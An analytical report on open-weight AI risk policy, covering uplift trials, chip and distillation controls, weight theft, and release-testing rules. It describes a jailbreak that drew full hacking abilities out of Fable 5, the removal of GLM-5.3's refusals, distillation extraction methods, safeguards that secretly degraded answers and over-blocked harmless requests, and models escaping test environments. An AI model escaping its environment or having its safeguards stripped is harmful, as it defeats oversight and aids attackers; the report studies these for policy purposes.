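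These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is around 7.5 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with AI having no effect, lowering the success rate somewhat through bad advice, or nearly doubling it. It rules out a very large effect of those models on novices. It also suggests that practical skill was a major obstacle, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed.

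The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. It also tested novices, and trained biologists might benefit more because they can already do the practical work and recognise a wrong answer. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

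Experiments cannot show how a real attacker would behave. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an event. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Writing these down in advance will make it harder for people to fit the first real attack to what they already believed. But the predictions concern how an attack would happen, so years without one would neither test them nor show that open weights are safe.

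### Observations that would favour each side

For software, the number of disclosed flaws cannot show whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, because it rises whenever either side searches harder. Confirmed break-ins are better evidence, especially if investigators record which model the attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own hardware. For biology, waiting for attacks would be reckless, so the evidence has to come from trials and from tests of the defences.

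| Evidence | Would favour attackers | Would favour defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | They rise sharply, and investigators trace many to downloaded models | They stay level while disclosures multiply |
| Victims | Organisations that patch promptly also get hacked | Most victims had ignored patches for months |
| Repeated scans of the same software | Each new model finds as many serious flaws as the last | Serious flaws become rarer, even with better models |
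| Time to install | It stays at weeks or months while exploits take hours | Most exposed systems get the patch before a reliable exploit exists |
| Laboratory trials with current models | People with AI clearly outperform those without it | A large trial finds little difference |
| Biological defences | Test orders for dangerous DNA get through, and vaccines still take years | Suppliers stop the orders, and vaccines reach people within weeks |

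## Slowing the spread through chips, distillation controls and weight security

A longer lag between leading developers and their followers would give people more time to patch software and prepare for outbreaks. Some governments and companies therefore want to make it harder for followers to catch up. A follower needs chips to train its models, and it can save months of work by copying a leader's model through distillation or by stealing its weights.

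### Amodei's three measures

In Anthropic's 27 July 2026 reply to the open letter on open weights, Dario Amodei rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead asked the US to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also asked that developers be required to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

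Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the US and use them for military superiority or repression. It could do this with a model it never publishes. His second concern is cyberattacks and biological attacks by other people. He expects chip controls to reduce that risk only indirectly, by hampering training outside the reach of American law. For readers who share only the second concern, the value of his measures depends on how many months they add to the lag.

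Critics accuse Anthropic of criticizing open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban, even though one would have protected American AI companies. This is a fair answer about bans, but chip and distillation controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

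In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about terrorists and small rogue states. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because they are physical objects that officials can count. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would visit data centres. Chips could also report their location, accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and stop working if nobody renewed their authorisation.

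Amodei wants to keep these chips out of China, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would urge China to guard its own. They point out that the US helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. Toner's objection applies to both proposals, since reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips every year. The comparison with uranium therefore fits the next frontier model better than it fits copies of the last one.

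### What chip controls can reach

A frontier developer uses large numbers of chips for months to train a model, and then needs more to serve its customers. If it cannot get enough, it has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or turn customers away. An attacker needs far fewer chips to run a published model.

The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got around this partly by renting chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

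On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if a data centre starts using them for such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. The department will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

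The limit is low for a company training a frontier model but high for almost anyone else. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 750 chips. Anthropic needed about 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which 750 chips could supply in roughly three hours. The rule could therefore slow the training of new models, but it would do little to stop people from altering or misusing published ones.

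The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the time the rule could gain. Cutting a follower's computing by a quarter would add about two months to the lag if the computing needed falls sixfold a year, or three months if it falls threefold. That would be a useful addition to a lag of four to seven months. The effect could be larger if the leading Chinese developers rent a larger share of their chips abroad than the national average, but smaller if they can find replacements or avoid detection.

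Enforcement has been weak. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

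Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to export to China. Singh does not report whether these companies used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. The rules did not cover renting abroad before November. If DePue is right, the controls failed to keep the best chips from the developers that mattered most.

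Critics also warn that cutting off sales will speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes Chinese analysts who expect this. One says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle much of the work of running existing models. Training new ones is harder, and the article identifies the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as a remaining bottleneck. Another analyst expects the gap between the top Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time". This admission deserves some weight because Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to play down the effect of American controls.

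Controls on new chips also do little about the base models developers already have. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking through post-training alone, which takes computing power but not a new initial training run. A developer with a strong base model could probably keep improving it for some time after its supply of new chips stopped.

Chip controls can delay both the Chinese state and careless Chinese developers, but they have no effect on careless developers in the US. The controls also reduce Nvidia's sales and require data centres around the world to find out who owns their customers. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now face licensing for advanced chips, regardless of use. Chinese hospitals and universities may also pay more for computing, even though their work is not a concern.

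### Copying a model through its own service

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities in three steps:

1. It writes a large number of prompts about a skill such as programming.
2. It sends them to the closed model's service and saves the answers.
3. It trains its own model to assign a high probability to each successive fragment of those answers, until it responds to new prompts in a similar way.

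Copiers can also ask the stronger model to grade their own model's attempts, or to write tasks for it to practise on. They especially value transcripts of the stronger model's reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A transcript contains the steps towards an answer, so the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

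Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Individual requests can look innocent. One example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

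Anthropic has published counts for several Chinese companies. Those in the table come from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). SCSP is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
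| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

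The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures should not be added. SCSP stresses that all such counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced about 151 billion tokens. This is about a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their small models from scratch. It is a lot of material for post-training, though it would not replace the initial training of a frontier model.

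Some companies allegedly used their own customers' questions. Infobae reports that Anthropic claims Moonshot AI secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. This would give Moonshot AI realistic prompts, but it would also send customers' private information to a company they had not chosen.

On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to Moonshot AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot AI has previously denied building its models through distillation.

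### The American response

PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies. He promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

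A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and let the president impose sanctions on them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports this approach but acknowledges that it would burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and businesses that had built products on Chinese open-weight models could face legal uncertainty. American developers share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows them to tell competitors.

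In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

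Some dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim as written cannot explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

### Blocking copiers

The three agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts and share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training.

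WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Fable 5's original safeguards could secretly give worse answers to customers suspected of copying the model, until protests in June led Anthropic to make the safeguards visible. Secrecy makes it harder for a copier to notice the worse answers and try another account. But a customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects can't tell that the answers are worse either.

The hidden safeguards also covered requests related to building frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that the border between such work and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. Researchers who study how models learn could therefore lose access to the best tools.

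In October Anthropic described new defences focused on Claude's reasoning. They limit how reasoning data can move between accounts, use a two-stage filter to catch extraction attempts, and impose bans, usage limits and charges on persistent abusers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that copiers now collect about 90 to 99 per cent less data. Anthropic told Reuters that the filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* in The Straits Times.

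According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic gave up significant revenue from the copiers. Anthropic expects that it and the copiers will keep adapting to each other, but it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

The reduction also applies only to Claude. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI then turned to GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published technical evidence for this. If this is true, Anthropic's defences may have changed which model the followers copied without slowing them down much. Followers need only one strong model to learn from, so these measures' success depends largely on the frontier developer with the weakest defences. Martindale adds that copiers can buy other people's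 conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

People also disagree about where legitimate use ends. SCSP's test is authorisation, so it considers distillation illicit if someone deceives a provider or evades its access controls. OpenAI's service agreement generally forbids customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, but the Astra allegations mainly concern breaches of contract that no court has established. The three agencies include gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download its weights. The signatories of July's open letter accepted action only against unlawful copying.

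Distillation controls mainly delay developers that depend on copying other models, whether they are careless companies or groups working for a hostile state. A state with capable researchers and plenty of chips would be delayed less, because it could create more of its own training data. The controls also give honest customers less access to a model's reasoning and subject them to more checks and mistaken blocks.

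### How much of the lag distillation explains

Nobody outside the companies knows how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot make them equal or better. The agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese AI development, which implies a large effect. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is for any particular developer.

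Benchmarks cannot settle this, because a model's score does not show how it acquired a skill. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. Its chart, based on Epoch AI's capability index, puts the best Chinese model about 3 points behind the American frontier in January 2025 and about 9 points behind that November. The gap grew even though the alleged distillation campaigns were under way throughout this period, but it might have grown faster without them.

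Z.ai is the most relevant case because it published GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another developer's model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the allegations. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Either the models Z.ai turned to were good enough to learn from, or GLM-5.3 gained most of its skill from Z.ai's own training on practical tasks.

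The defences Anthropic introduced in 2026 offer a partial test of how much distillation mattered. If the next Chinese models fall further behind while their developers' chip supply stays about the same, distillation was probably important. If the models keep up, distillation may have mattered little, or the companies may have copied Astra instead.

### Keeping weights from thieves

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets all its abilities at once. If the thief publishes the weights, the defenders' head start ends that day.

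In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define five security levels by the attackers a developer can probably stop:

1. Amateurs with about $1,000 and a few days.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
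5. Those states' highest-priority operations, with up to $1 billion and years to prepare.

A developer has to protect the whole system to reach a given security level, because a thief can choose the easiest way in. Strong encryption does not help if an employee with permission to read the weights copies them for someone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim for protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly RAND's third security level. They think keeping out the most capable states is implausible, and that trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. They also worry less about a rival superpower stealing weights than about anyone publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, since terrorists would then have it too.

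More modest security measures include requiring multi-factor authentication, giving staff access to weights only when they need it, and vetting employees more thoroughly. Governments could help by telling companies about the methods foreign spies use.

Meta's first LLaMA model is the best-known case of restricted weights leaking. In February 2023, Meta announced that it would share the weights with approved researchers for non-commercial use, but it could not control what all of them did with the files. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan, and people could download them without Meta's approval.

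A leak becomes more likely with every person who holds a copy of the weights. If each of 1,000 approved researchers independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 50 researchers, it is about 5 per cent. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic avoided this risk by letting partners use Mythos Preview through a service without holding the weights.

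Good weight security can delay a careless developer or criminal group that would otherwise use stolen weights, but it may only slow a hostile state that makes theft a priority. It mostly burdens the developer protecting the weights and its staff, who have to accept slower work and closer scrutiny. Customers notice little, so weight security burdens outsiders less than chip or distillation controls do, but it cannot stop another company from training a comparable model and publishing the weights.

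## Testing requirements, bans and agreements on release

Controls on chips, distillation and theft can delay a follower, but they don't prohibit anyone from publishing a model. Some governments have therefore considered rules on release or use. One careless release would end the defenders' head start, so these rules have to cover the developer with the fewest safeguards, and someone has to notice quickly if that developer breaks them.

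### American policy up to June 2026

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, examined open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

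In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Its AI Action Plan, issued that July, encouraged American open-weight models and left the decision to publish with their developers.

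The government became more cautious after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how its review works:

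1. Government agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government, before any wider release.

The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues add that companies declining the review may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

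Keeping tests classified prevents developers from training a model specifically to do well on them. But developers also can't check whether a model is over the threshold, and a foreign company that wanted to follow the American standard couldn't find out what it is.

The review could also shorten the trusted partners' head start, because they get access only after it ends. Suppose that without a review, the partners would get access four months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A 30-day review would leave them about three months. The loss may be smaller than that, because other developers cannot distil the model until someone outside the government can use it, which could delay the open-weight model too.

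### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers to bar all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic.

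According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Khawam asks whether using a model on an American company's servers legally counts as an export.

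The government imposed the export controls because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to get the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 out of Fable 5. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

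Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is correct, the government shut down a closed model over a capability that other widely available models already had.

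On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

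In a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls were also lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

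Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's test results are right.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. OpenAI objected when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

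The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. The fastest power the US government has used so far therefore works best on developers that have kept control of their models.

### The proposed curbs on Chinese models

In July, after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Trump administration officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* summarises an Axios report on plans that had circulated since 2025. The plans included security warnings, rules based on supply-chain powers, and an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for problems.

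The New York Times reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Lutnick and Bessent also debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the administration backed off after technology companies objected. July's open letter had made their objections public. The administration decided to focus on making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

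Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. An earlier listing gives some evidence of how much this would have achieved. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, in January 2025 for other reasons. Because the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, it did not prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 or anyone from downloading them.

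In November officials discussed a milder measure that might require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, The Straits Times reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, runs a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. In Congress, the CHINA FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

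These measures bind American users. The government could enforce them fairly well against federal agencies and large companies, but it would rarely find out what someone runs on a private server. The measures might protect the US from hidden sabotage or dependence on Chinese suppliers, but The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* concludes that an American ban would do little to reduce the security threat.

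A ban could make oversight harder. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to deter regulated companies from using Chinese models. He warned that if the risk also deterred the large cloud providers, start-ups would move to "sketchier providers".

### Testing without open weights

The White House met leading AI companies on 4 August to explain the voluntary tests planned under the June order. It told them that open-weight models would be exempt, but reports differ on which ones. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) describes an exemption for Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes one for American models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes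 a general exemption for cheaper open models. The framework's text would show which models are exempt, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was generally reluctant to regulate because a formal regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. He also wanted to support American open-source AI. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea", but does not think this exempts them from requirements to reduce risk.

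The second position is more convincing. A test before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake afterwards. Even without the exemption, Z.ai could have declined the voluntary tests. But American companies that publish weights might have agreed, and the exemption means the government does not ask them. CAISI can still test open-weight models after publication, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

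On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. The Associated Press (2026) described the arrangement in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports what the companies agreed to in December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** Each forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce internal controls.
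- **By 31 January 2027:** Minimum standards for these controls are in place, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a reasonable response to that summer's escapes from test environments. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, but no Chinese developers. None of the commitments covers the decision to publish weights. The auditors and board committees would probably notice a breach first, and the public would depend on them or the company to disclose it.

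MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing or substantially changing them. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

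That last provision stops the government from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also means an understaffed agency could let a dangerous one through. If the developer published the weights on day 61, a finding on day 70 would come too late to prevent the release.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act already binds anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, including foreign companies. These providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

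Developers that publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it forbids commercial use or requires some users to get a separate commercial licence. The licences of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 impose extra conditions on companies above a revenue threshold, so they probably do not qualify.

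No part of the exemption applies to a model that poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights gives people information about a model but does not make it less dangerous, and the Act's preamble notes that compliance may be harder after an open release.

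The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model with 750 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is below the threshold, even though the model may be very good at hacking. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it first has to find out what the model can do.

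Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to reduce the risks or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

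Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, so the Commission could use all these powers on the model if it counts as a systemic risk. An order to withdraw GLM-5.3 could stop Z.ai from offering it in the EU, but would not remove copies from people's computers. A fine would matter to Z.ai only if it has assets in the EU or wants to do business there.

### China's choice

The Chinese government has the most direct power over Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators wrote these rules mainly to address content, and the rules do not require companies to test a model's hacking ability before posting its weights publicly.

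*China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers thought the government might tighten control over open-weight models. These models had been crucial to China's competition with the US, but they were approaching the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thought China might find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

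Events since then only partly fit his prediction. Several companies have reduced their models' offensive skills after government warnings, and DeepSeek has adopted its own conditions for publishing weights. But Z.ai still published GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay. This was the first delay in China for publicly stated safety reasons that Concordia AI's researcher knew of. It is a useful precedent, although Z.ai chose the length of the delay and judged the results itself.

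A compulsory version could reach these developers before they publish, which no American or European rule can guarantee. China has reason to want one, because criminals can use the same weights to attack Chinese hospitals and banks. But foreigners would struggle to check how strictly the Chinese government enforced the rule, and the government might exempt companies it wants to promote.

### If a foreign developer publishes without testing

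*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that current rules are not equipped for the risks from model weights that nobody can recall after release. To see what better rules could do, suppose that a developer abroad trains a model that writes exploits much better than any existing open-weight model. The developer skips the required tests and posts the weights on Hugging Face and on a platform outside American and European control.

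| Rule | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | What it can still do after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test | Developers with business or assets in the country | The weights appear without a test result | Punish the developer and deter the next release |
| Capability threshold | Developers whose models exceed it | Someone tests the model | Trigger the other rules |
| Platform duty | Sites that host weights | The files are on a public page | Remove the files and make copies harder to find |
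| Cloud duty | Companies that rent out computing power | Checks on customers and hosted models | Stop open commercial use on large clouds |
| Liability | Developers and hosts that courts can reach | A victim traces the harm | Pay compensation |
| US–China understanding | Both governments, and through them their developers | Either side tests the published weights | Press the other government to act against the developer |

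**Compulsory tests** would have been most useful before the release. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for such tests, wants governments to test successors to GLM-5.3 too, Kumari reports. Once the weights are public, the government can run the tests itself. The results come too late to prevent the release, but defenders can learn from them which systems the model can attack.

**A capability threshold** can fit the danger better than a count of training calculations because it is based on the skill that people are worried about, but someone has to measure that skill. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared. If nobody has tested a model before its release, other rules that depend on the threshold might have to wait about that long.

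**Hosting platforms** could remove the model much faster if they did not have to wait for a government assessment. At GLM-5.3's rate of about 410,000 downloads a month, a 20-day wait would allow about 270,000 downloads. Many of these would be repeated or automatic, but one person who kept a copy could share it elsewhere. It would be better for platforms to require proof of testing before hosting any very large new model, even though this would delay some harmless ones. The foreign platform in this example could ignore the request.

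**Cloud providers** matter because few people own enough hardware to run a model of this size. A provider can easily remove the model from its public catalogue. Detecting it on rented machines is harder, because the provider would have to inspect customers' private work and an attacker can rename or alter the files. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers give attention to the companies that provide access to models, and abandon export controls that don't work. A duty on cloud providers would reduce careless commercial use and inconvenience some criminals, but not those who own their machines or rent them from an uncooperative provider.

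An article on Just Security objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check everyone who downloads the weights, which would defeat the purpose of open access. It proposes judging each model separately. A threshold that covers only a few very capable models would fit that proposal, since most users would never notice it.

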